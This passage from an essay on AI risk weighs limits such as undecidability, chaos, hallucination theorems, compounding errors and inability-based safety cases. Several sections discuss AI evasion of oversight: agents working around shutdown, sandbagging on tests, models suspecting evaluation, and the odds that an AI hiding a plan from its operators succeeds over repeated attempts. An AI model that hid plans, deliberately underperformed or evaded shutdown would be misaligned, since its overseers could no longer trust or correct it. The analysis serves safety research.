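Alfonseca and colleagues prove a version of this for harm. If we had a perfect harm-checker, we could take any program and build a longer one that runs the original and then, if the original stops, does something harmful. The longer program harms people only if the original stops, so we could use the harm-checker to determine whether any program stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm-checker can exist.

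Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could contain a superintelligence, which is more than their proof supports. The proof rules out a method that gives the right answer about every program, but people do not need to check every program. It is easy to prove that a program that prints "hello" and stops will not launch a missile. A checker could also be allowed to answer "don't know", and its operators could refuse to run any program that received that answer. The paper excludes this solution by requiring a control method to let every harmless program run, though a cautious operator might accept blocking some harmless ones.

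Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that the same techniques could not work on a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They may well be right about the difficulty, but Rice's theorem does not prove it for any particular machine.

The halting problem does not arise for a language model on its own, because the model processes an input of a given length in a fixed number of arithmetic steps. Testers could in principle try every input up to some maximum length, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens. The obstacle for the model alone is therefore the amount of computation required. Systems with unlimited external memory, however, can act as universal computers, for which the halting problem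 does arise.

Rice's theorem undermines the idea that people can always predict a machine's behaviour from its instructions, but it gives no reason to expect harm from any given AI.

### Repeatable but unpredictable

A deterministic rule can be hard to predict even when it fits on one line. Start with a number x between 0 and 1, and keep replacing it with 4x(1 − x). Anyone who starts from exactly the same number and rounds in the same way will get exactly the same sequence. But two starting points that differ by one millionth soon give completely different results:

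| Steps | Starting from 0.300000 | Starting from 0.300001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

On average the gap doubles at each step, so a starting error of ε grows to about ε × 2ⁿ after n steps. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, an error of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps. Mathematicians call this sensitivity to small differences chaos. Better measurement helps little, because predicting 40 steps ahead instead of 20 requires knowing the starting number to within a millionth of a millionth.

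Turing knew about this sensitivity. He wrote that moving a single electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche killed a man a year later. He thought digital computers escaped the problem because their parts are always in one definite state or another, and a small error in voltage does not change the state. This describes the hardware well, but the numbers a computer calculates can still be chaotic, as they are in the table.

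Language models can behave this way too. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) reports an experiment that made pairs of runs of a small model in a feedback loop. Both runs in a pair had the same start and differed only in how the computer grouped its calculations into batches. The runs drifted apart in 190 of 192 pairs where the loop was chaotic, but stayed together in 182 of 192 where it repeated a regular cycle. When the shapes of the calculations also stayed fixed, the two runs in every pair were identical to the last bit. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that small disturbances in a model's early layers either vanish or grow rapidly.

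Unpredictable details do not always lead to unpredictable results. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* also describes a setting in which two models answered 90 and 96 out of 96 questions correctly, and the batching changed none of their answers. Similarly, someone playing against a strong chess program cannot predict its next move but is fairly sure who will win.

### Chaos also limits the AI

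If chaos prevents people from predicting a machine, it also prevents the machine from predicting the world. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson use this to challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would have practically unlimited power. They argue that no physical intelligence could calculate the whole future, as the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect doing from the position of every particle, because it could not measure the present exactly and chaos makes even tiny errors grow. Weather forecasts, for example, are useful for several days, but after about ten days they are worse than guessing from historical records for that place. More computing power could extend the limit somewhat but not remove it.

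Heninger and Johnson apply this to manipulation. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how chaotic the whole brain is. They think chaos probably makes some important human behaviour impossible to predict. If so, even a superintelligence would find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

Premise 4 of this bound argument is very secure, because no advance in AI could make measurements perfect. Premise 3, here the claim that the harm requires accurate long-range prediction, is much weaker. Several commenters on the essay objected that one can control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. A good pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it without calculating its whole path.

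Under the rule in the table, if x is exactly 0.75, it stays there, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. If it is slightly off, the error doubles at every step. Suppose a controller can measure x to within 0.001 and can nudge it slightly after each step. Without nudges, it could not predict x beyond about ten steps. With them, it can correct each error before the error doubles more than once, and so keep x within about 0.002 of 0.75 indefinitely.

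However, one commenter pointed out that the controller has to keep watching, because control over a chaotic system ends soon after contact does. Another wrote that people are easy to manipulate and that many human manipulators already do it well without superintelligence. Someone replied that if human minds are chaotic enough, a retreat in the countryside might still free a person from an AI's influence. Both could be right, because a manipulator may be able to defraud someone in one afternoon of contact.

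Chaos therefore makes it less likely that an AI could work out a chain of small causes, set it going and wait years for the intended result. It offers less protection against an AI that watches events and adjusts its plan. Such an AI would need continued access to information and to some means of acting, so cutting off that access would stop it from making those adjustments.

### Does harm require a will?

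The remaining claim is that a deterministic machine has no will of its own. Many philosophers would reject the reasoning behind it because they are compatibilists, who believe that free will can exist even if prior causes fix every event. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) reports that almost 60 percent of the professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists. To decide whether a defendant acted freely, a judge asks whether he planned the crime or was sleepwalking, not whether his nerve cells obeyed the laws of physics.

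List argues that an AI system would have free will if it acted on goals and beliefs, had alternatives to choose from, and its goals and beliefs controlled what it did. To test for these three conditions, he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining or predicting what something does by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. For example, we predict whether a colleague will come to work tomorrow by thinking about her plans, not her neurons. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour people can usefully and extensively predict in this way is an intentional system. List treats successful explanations of this kind as evidence that the system really is an agent.

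List argues that whether a deterministic machine has alternatives depends on the level at which we describe it. In the chaotic rule above, for example, 0.1 leads to 0.36 and 0.3 leads to 0.84. Someone who knows only that x is below one half cannot say which half the next value will be in, although the exact value of x allows only one result. List thinks choices belong to the coarser level, where we talk about goals and actions rather than individual operations in a chip. A critic could object that this relabels our ignorance of the details as the machine's freedom.

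Philosophers also disagree about whether language models have beliefs at all. The models may give inconsistent answers when a question is reworded, which suggests that nothing stable lies behind the answers. List cites the reply that accurate internal representations of the world would help a model predict text, so whether it has them is largely a matter for experiment. He does not attribute free will to thermostats or chess computers, because simpler explanations account for what they do. He also separates free will from consciousness, so a system could have free will without feeling anything.

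We can decide whether a machine is dangerous without settling these questions. A heat-seeking missile has no will, but it is dangerous because it corrects its course towards its target. When the target turns, the missile turns too, so it can reach the target by many different paths. Testers can look for the same kind of behaviour in an AI agent by blocking one way of completing a task and seeing whether the agent finds another.

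A missile can correct for very few things. If the aircraft it is chasing lands and the crew hide in a cellar, the missile cannot search the building. An agent that reads an error message and tries a different command can get around many more obstacles, possibly including attempts to switch it off, as instrumental convergence would predict. How dangerous the agent is depends on which obstacles it can overcome and which results its training and instructions direct it towards. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, it is hard to argue that agents cannot correct their course in this way.

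The intentional stance can also exaggerate the danger. Someone who thinks of an AI as a person may expect ambition or resentment that nothing in its training would produce. List's rule of attributing agency only where it explains more than a simpler account is a useful check. If an agent appears to resist being switched off so that it can finish its work, testers can give it a task that it will finish sooner by shutting down. If it still resists, the resistance must have another cause, perhaps that the agent is copying stories about robots.

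### Where determinism helps safety

Repeatable behaviour makes an AI easier to investigate. Suppose an agent deletes a company's records, and an engineer suspects that a misleading email caused the mistake. She can replay the session without the email and see whether the agent still deletes the records. If the software is not repeatable, a different result might come from rounding differences rather than the missing email. A faithful replay requires the same weights, software and hardware, and a record of everything the agent received, because the websites it visited may have changed.

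Repeatability also helps auditors, who can rerun a sample of a company's logged requests and check that the results match. A match would be good evidence that the company used the model it claimed to use. Without repeatability, an honest company could fail this check. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that evaluations and automated graders already rely on greedy decoding being repeatable, although it is not. Du and colleagues tried a fix that needs little extra computation, recalculating the final scores more precisely whenever the top candidates were close. This made exact matches considerably more common for small batches, but the benefit disappeared with batches of eight or more.

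Developers want repeatable models partly because they can make reinforcement learning more stable. In reinforcement learning, one program usually generates the model's answers and another updates its weights, and the two may round differently. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch made the reward collapse partway through training. Making both programs do identical arithmetic prevented the collapse, as did a statistical correction. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the lab's method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

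*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and treats variation as essential to how language models work. Safety testers have a practical reason to keep some variation. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in every thousand attempts at its normal temperature, a single test at temperature zero will probably miss it, but if a million users each asked once, about a thousand would receive it. Testers therefore need many varied runs to find such an answer, and they need to be able to replay a run exactly to study it.

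Determinism helps prediction most when a controller is small and does not change. Turing described a wheel that clicks between three positions unless a lever stops it. A table with six entries covers everything it can do. A railway controller that responds to twenty on-off sensors has about a million possible inputs, and a computer can check them all. But the Manchester machine had about 10^50,000 possible states, which is too many to check.

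Engineers can put a controller of this kind between an AI and dangerous equipment. For example, a language model might recommend how fast a hospital pump should deliver a drug, while a separate circuit blocks any rate above a fixed maximum. Engineers can verify the circuit completely without knowing what the model will recommend. The circuit protects patients from an extreme overdose, but not from a dose within the limit that is wrong for a particular patient. Such controllers also work only where people can define the danger by a few measurable quantities, which is much harder to do for lies than for the speed of a pump.

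## Do errors and proven limits cap what language models can do?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that some weaknesses of language models are permanent. They expect five to persist in larger models: false statements, poor use of long inputs, reasoning that completes familiar patterns instead of drawing inferences, unreliable use of retrieved documents, and poor coordination of images with text. They trace these to limits on what programs can compute, what a finite model can store, and what it can learn from a finite sample, and conclude that failures grow along with ability.

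The theorems behind claims about what language models cannot do concern a single run of a network, a model that has completed only the first stage of training, or every possible computer program. Few of these resemble an agent that can keep notes and run commands on a computer.

### One pass through the network

In a shell game, a ball is hidden under one of five cups and the cups are swapped around. The obvious way to find the ball from a list of a thousand swaps is to update its position after each one. A transformer cannot do that before it produces its first token, because it has a fixed number of layers and passes the input through each of them once. Each layer works on every part of the input at the same time, so the model does an enormous amount of arithmetic but relatively few steps in sequence.

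Theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) defines TC⁰ as a class of problems solved by circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow at most polynomially with the input's length, while the longest path from input to output must stay the same length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only TC⁰ problems in one pass if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length.

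If TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, one pass cannot solve every system of linear equations. Most theorists believe it is smaller, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect any design parallel enough to train at huge scale will have a similar weakness.

They also state that the theorem is narrow in scope. It concerns exact answers to every instance of a problem and applies only once the inputs are long enough, so a transformer might handle all the input sizes that matter in practice. It also doesn't apply to a model that reads its own output, as a chatbot does for every token after the first.

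Some writers claim more than the theorem supports. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, include multi-digit addition among the tasks that a fixed number of layers cannot do, but addition is in TC⁰. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right produces one and every column in between passes it on, and a circuit can check this for all the columns at once. Yuan and colleagues describe several experiments in which trained models get carries wrong, but those failures reflect what the models learned and do not establish a limit on what they could compute.

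Yuan and colleagues also attribute low scores in advanced mathematics to the intrinsic difficulty of the reasoning, and cite GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2 percent on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath benchmark. GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a corrected version by September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

### Writing out the steps

A model can win the shell game by writing down the ball's position after each swap. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) works out how much such steps add. The results below depend on the same kind of unproven but widely accepted conjecture.

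| Steps written for an input of length n | What a suitable transformer can do |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including the shell game |
| About n² | Also find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

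The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The transformer has no tape, so it has to reconstruct the symbol under the machine's head from its earlier output. It adds up the head's past movements to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there, and reads what the machine wrote then.

This proves that suitable weights exist for a slightly idealised transformer, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps may take too much computation in practice. Still, the TC⁰ limit applies only to a single pass of the model, and developers removed it from the whole system when they let models write before answering.

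The limit may help safety because a model that cannot do a long chain of reasoning within a single pass has to write it out, and people can try to read it. But they would learn little if the model wrote in a form they could not follow.

### A notebook of unlimited size

Even a model that writes out its steps can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that many proofs of a transformer's power implicitly let the window or the numerical precision grow with the size of the problem. Those proofs describe a series of ever larger models, whereas a company deploys a single model with a fixed window and needs another program to decide which text the model sees next.

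Cui and colleagues show that this other program largely determines what the system can compute. If the program replaces the window's contents with a summary whenever the window fills up, as several coding assistants do, the system has a fixed amount of memory however long it runs. It therefore cannot check whether two arbitrarily long passages are identical. If the program instead moves the window along the text and adds each new token to the end, the system has memory proportional to the length of its input. If the model can read and write an external store of unlimited size, the system can compute anything that any computer can.

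Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated this last case with an existing model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B. Given a read-write memory and a set of prompts, and with no change to its weights, the model exactly simulated a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) points out, as a weakness of this result, that separate software had to interpret the exchanges between the model and its memory. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, draw the same contrast between one bounded pass and a universal system with memory.

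We can infer little about risk from whether a system has a fixed memory or is universal. A laptop's memory is fixed, so a system with fixed memory need not be weak. Even a cheap computer is universal apart from its finite memory, and nobody considers it a threat. Cui and colleagues remark that an agent able to run Python programs is universal whatever model it contains. These theorems do not address whether the model can find the right program and run it without mistakes.

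### Why some false statements always remain

A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a language model produces. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that no model can avoid them entirely. They treat truth as a function that assigns one correct answer to every question, and count a model as hallucinating if it gets any answer wrong. The proof uses diagonalisation, the method by which Georg Cantor showed that some infinite sets are larger than others. List all the models, list all the questions, and choose a truth that contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

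| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | yes | **no** |
| The truth | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. When questions have more than two possible answers, one can also choose a correct answer to the hundredth question that differs from the answers of the first hundred models, and likewise for every other question. The fifth model is then wrong about every question from the fifth onwards, so it makes infinitely many errors.

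Xu and colleagues define the truth in their proof by taking the models' answers and choosing different ones. They show that for every model there is some possible truth that it gets wrong, but not that every model must be wrong about chemistry or the capital of France. The theorem applies even to a simple program that adds any two whole numbers correctly, because the program would be wrong if the right answer were something other than the sum.

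Unlike the TC⁰ limit, this one applies to whole systems. The proof covers every computer program that always gives an answer, so it still holds if you add a calculator or a second model to check the first. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models need outside help, such as retrieved documents and human supervision. These can supply facts the model lacks, but if human thinking is also a computation, the theorem covers people as well.

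The limit is also permanent, which leaves premise 3, that the harm requires an AI with no errors. Almost no harm requires that. Suppose a model is wrong about every question longer than 10,000 words and right about all the others. It is wrong about infinitely many questions, but if only one question in a million that users ask is that long, its error rate is one in a million. The theorem is equally compatible with a model that is wrong half the time. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that with enough good data, developers can make the probability of an error as small as they like, even though infinitely many errors remain possible.

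Mohsin and colleagues extend the argument to the halting problem. If a model that always answers yes or no were wrong about only finitely many programs, someone could correct it with a list of those exceptions and so solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The model must therefore make infinitely many errors, and the same is true of a superintelligence unless it can answer "I don't know". They also argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of arbitrary facts, but people have the same limit and keep written records to work around it.

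### An error rate for birthdays

Xu and colleagues' theorem sets no error rate, but another proof does, under narrower conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider a base model, one that has completed only the first stage of training, and assume that its training text contained no errors. They compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them:

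err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements it might produce. The term err_c is the error rate of a classifier that sorts an equal mix of true statements and random errors, accepting a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|. The last term, δ, is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning the probability it gives a group of statements matches how often they occur in the training text.

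If the classifier accepts many errors, the model must produce errors often, because it gave each of them a probability of more than 1 ÷ |E|. If the classifier rejects many truths, those truths together make up very little of the model's output, because each has a tiny probability and there are few truths compared with errors. But in a calibrated model, the low-probability statements must still have the right total probability, so most of that total goes to errors.

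Birthdays show the effect clearly because they follow no pattern and each person has 364 wrong dates for one right one. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once has probably missed many others. An earlier version of this result, by Kalai and Vempala, did not depend on whether statements were true. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that version would count a model trained on Wikipedia as hallucinating whenever the model produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a correct one.

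A model can avoid the errors by answering "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues say that later training discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A random guess at a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose about 0.99 points on average. So this limit depends partly on how people grade models.

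The rest of the system can also help reduce errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. A program could ask three times and discard answers that disagree, or look the date up. Neither would work every time, since a model may repeat a mistake and a website may have the wrong date.

### Small errors over many steps

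Perhaps an error rate that is tolerable in one answer becomes fatal in a long piece of work. Yann LeCun has made this argument against models that produce text one token at a time. If each step has a probability e of going wrong, and a single error spoils the result, then n steps all succeed with probability

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If an agent has a 1 percent chance of making an error at each step, and any error ruins the task, it will complete a 100-step task 37 percent of the time and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. If AI agents work this way, they will not carry out any plan that takes thousands of steps until their errors become extremely rare.

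The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that errors occur independently, and that none are repaired. Programmers, for example, rely on repairing their errors to finish their work. If checks catch and repair 95 percent of an agent's errors, the effective error rate falls from 1 percent to 0.05 percent per step, and a thousand-step task succeeds about 61 percent of the time. Reaching 90 percent would require catching and repairing about 99 percent of errors. This calculation also assumes that errors are independent and that repairs introduce no new ones.

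How well an agent can correct its errors depends on the task. When a program crashes, the agent gets an error message and can go back to the last version that worked. But an agent cannot take back a threatening email it sent to the wrong person, and if it has misunderstood its instructions, it may check every step against the same misunderstanding.

Yuan and colleagues offer a different mathematical version of LeCun's argument. If each step can magnify an existing error by a factor of up to L, an initial error of ε may grow to Lᵏ × ε after k steps. But this is only an upper limit, and errors need not grow even when it is high. Writing out intermediate steps can even shrink errors. A model that is 93 percent confident that the next digit is 7 will probably write "7", and later steps then read an exact digit instead of an uncertain one. Written reasoning therefore suffers less from a gradual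 build-up of small inaccuracies than from occasional outright mistakes.

Guo (2026) claims in a doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, that past a certain depth of reasoning, accuracy falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts and no amount of training can help. Guo estimates this depth at between 19 and 31 for twelve kinds of transformer. Even if Guo is right, the limit applies only to a model working without tools. Guo also reports that systems with tools outperform reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 on a test of software work, at about a third of the cost per task.

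### What the 80 percent horizon reveals

METR's time horizons provide a check on LeCun's assumptions. The philosopher Toby Ord has proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured in human working time. If h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is then

P = 2^(−t ÷ h)

Under Ord's model, an AI system that succeeds half the time on tasks of length h would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks about 0.32 times as long. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, so Ord's model would put its 80 percent horizon at about 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, only 0.09 times the 50 percent horizon.

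Claude therefore failed short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would predict, given how well it did on long ones. One explanation is that tasks differ in kind as well as length. Suppose an agent always fails 16 percent of tasks, because each requires some skill it lacks, and fails the others at a constant rate. The ratio of the two horizons would then be 0.09, as METR found. Other explanations remain possible, because this result comes from one model and METR estimated both horizons from the same fitted curve.

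If failures cluster in this way, LeCun's formula underestimates the agent's chance of success on tasks that suit it, where it can keep going for hours, and overestimates its chance on tasks that don't. Repeated attempts would not help with the unsuitable tasks. Someone planning to misuse the agent would also find it hard to know in advance whether a new task suited it.

### The puzzles that models could not finish

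*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee and colleagues, June 2025), the Apple paper that Marcus cited, seemed to show models' reasoning breaking down altogether. The researchers gave models puzzles of increasing difficulty. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models did well with few disks but failed completely with more. When the puzzles became very hard, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the finding of "complete accuracy collapse beyond certain complexities" as evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what models can do.

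A sudden collapse is what LeCun's formula would predict, however, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. Suppose a model understands the puzzle perfectly but makes a slip in one move out of a thousand:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of no slip |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models the correct method did not help much. This suggests that the models failed because they couldn't carry out a long procedure without slips, rather than because they couldn't discover the procedure.

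Critics, including the researcher Alex Lawsen, objected to the experiment's design. The longest solutions would not fit within the models' output limits, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list of moves short. The experiment also included unsolvable river-crossing puzzles, and models were marked wrong for not solving them. When critics asked for a program that would print the moves, rather than the moves themselves, models could write one. A programmer would do the same, and an agent with access to a computer could then run the program. These objections weaken the evidence that models cannot reason, but the models did have difficulty following a long procedure by hand.

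Later in 2025, Meyerson and colleagues described a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they had several fresh runs of a language model vote on each move. Voting makes errors much rarer. If each run is wrong 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, a majority of five is wrong about once in 100,000 moves, and a majority of nine about once in 80 million. But people had divided the puzzle into steps that a model could judge one at a time. Few real plans can be divided so neatly, and voting can't correct a misconception that every run shares.

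### When one success is enough

LeCun's argument is less reassuring when harm requires only one success in many attempts. A task that needs a thousand correct steps will almost always fail if each step has a 1 percent error rate. By the same arithmetic, someone who sends a thousand fraudulent messages, each with a 1 percent chance of success, will almost certainly deceive at least one person. The sender should expect about ten victims and loses very little from the messages that fail.

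Many attacks on software tolerate failure, because an agent can try a thousand ways into a network and needs only one to work. An error rate too high for accounting work therefore does little to protect the targets, unless failed attempts alert someone who then blocks the agent. Automated propaganda also tolerates failure, since a message that most readers ignore can still influence the rest.

Errors give more protection against harms that require a long series of correct steps. Someone without training who follows an AI's instructions for making a pathogen may not recognise a wrong instruction, and may learn of the mistake only weeks later, when the cultures fail. An expert could spot the error, so unreliability protects people more against amateurs than against trained biologists. Unreliability also protects people against an AI that has to hide a plan from its operators for months, because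 the AI cannot undo a mistake that reveals the plan. If each of 50 steps has a 95 percent chance of passing unnoticed, the whole plan has about an 8 percent chance of doing so.

That figure is for a single attempt. If people shut the system down after the first failure, it gets no second attempt. But they may mistake the failure for an ordinary malfunction, correct the visible symptom and put the system back to work. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is about 64 percent.

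## Which harms need abilities that present systems lack?

The theorems about language models do not settle whether a particular model would help someone break into a power station, so a developer deciding whether to release that model usually makes an inability argument. This is a bound argument about a single system, and the evidence for premise 1 is that the system failed tests.

### Building an inability argument

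*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks, describing each harm by its attacker, method and target. In one case, a person with technical skills but no security training looks for flaws in the systems that run critical national infrastructure. The developer examines the easiest routes to serious harm first, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

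Testers cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so they use stand-ins such as capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find and exploit a planted flaw to recover a hidden string of characters. A score means little by itself, so the testers also need to know how people do on the same exercises. Suppose untrained people solve 10 percent of them and apprentices in computer security solve 60 percent. The developer then has to show that an untrained person using the model stays below the apprentices' level.

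A low score is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the testers tried hard to elicit it. Thorough elicitation means giving the model tools such as a web browser, building it into an agent, rewriting the prompts and training it further on similar problems, until more effort brings little improvement. How far the testers need to go depends on the attacker they are concerned about. A novice will probably type questions into a chat window, while an intelligence agency may have a private collection of software flaws to train the model on.

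Testers will still miss something, so the developer needs a margin. Roughly, the argument holds only if

s + e + g < T

where s is the model's score, e is what better elicitation would have added, g is what users will gain from new tools after release, and T is the score at which the harm becomes a serious possibility. Testers measure only s directly. If s is 30, T is 60, and e and g are 10 each, the developer has 10 points to spare. A successor that scores 45 would still look safe on the test, but the total would be 65.

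Even a score of zero leaves some doubt about whether a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds in 5.8 percent of attempts will fail 50 times in a row about one time in twenty, so 50 straight failures cannot rule out that success rate. It is more than enough for an attacker who can try a thousand times and needs to succeed once.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would suit early systems but not later ones. It expected models to cross dangerous thresholds eventually, after which developers would have to argue that the models would not use those abilities to cause unacceptable harm. This has now partly happened. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1 capabilities", which relate to making known chemical and biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to prevent their misuse. The company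 still makes an inability argument about CB-2, which concerns new weapons.

### How the argument fails

Goemans and colleagues point out that developers may have commercial reasons to choose tasks that their models do badly on. Tests can also be flawed unintentionally. A checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) includes circularity, which means designing a test on the assumption that AI lacks an ability, then offering the result as evidence that AI lacks it. For example, testers who believe that no model can get past the early stages of an attack might stop every run after an hour, and so never see one get further.

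A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues thought that models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this. They suggested further training as a check, since training a model on correct solutions may bring out an ability it has withheld. By November 2026 there was more reason to worry about models that recognise tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Such suspicion weakens the assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, though it is not itself sandbagging.

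Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two further limitations: models may have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, and abilities may change suddenly with scale. The margin would not cover a sudden change, because developers base the margin for the next model on how much earlier ones improved.

Tests can also overstate or understate what a model could do in real conditions. A practice network with nobody defending it makes an attack easier than it would be in reality. A volunteer in an experiment may give up sooner than a terrorist would, which makes the model look less useful than it is. After release, users build new tools around a model, and a developer who has published the weights cannot take them back. For attacks that nobody has thought of yet, Goemans and colleagues rely on monitoring, a commitment to revise the argument and a plan for taking the model offline.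 They concede that harm could occur before monitoring detects it.

The threshold can also change. Anthropic's August report records changes to its thresholds for automated AI research and new weapons. A company may have good reasons to redefine a threshold, but anyone comparing its conclusions from one year to the next has to check that they are based on the same definition.

### Faulty decisions and accumulated damage

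Some harms require almost nothing of an AI except that people act on its output. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 descriptions of risk from 74 earlier documents and sorts them by cause and effect. One of its categories is unequal performance across groups. If a program that screens job applications is less accurate for people from one region, its inaccuracy harms them, so pointing out what the program can't do could not show that it is harmless. For about a fifth of the risks they coded, Slattery and colleagues could not clearly assign the cause to people or to AI, either because the description was ambiguous or because the risk arose from how the two interact. Testing the model alone would miss a risk that arises from the interaction.

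Harms of this kind might add up to something much worse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to existential catastrophe. On the decisive route, an extremely capable AI causes one abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society over a long period, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. The disruptions include misinformation, loss of privacy, biased decisions, malicious use and damage to economic and political institutions. Kasirzadeh compares the process to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

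This argument depends on damage outpacing repair. Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100 points, AI disruptions remove 5 points a year, and repairs restore 4. After fifty years the society has 50 points left, and a 60-point shock that it would have survived at the start now destroys it. If repairs restore 5 points a year instead, resilience stays at 100 and the society survives the same shock. Courts, journalists, engineers and regulators all repair such damage, but nobody has measured whether they repair it as fast as it occurs.

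The component harms are well documented, but there is much less evidence that they combine in this way or that the resulting collapse would be permanent. Still, a capability limit cannot rule out the accumulative route, because that route requires no ability that present systems lack. Ruling it out requires showing that societies can repair the damage.

### Winning an argument

Persuasion requires more ability than making a faulty decision, and AI already does it better than most people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then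 rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than members of the public did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of the debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

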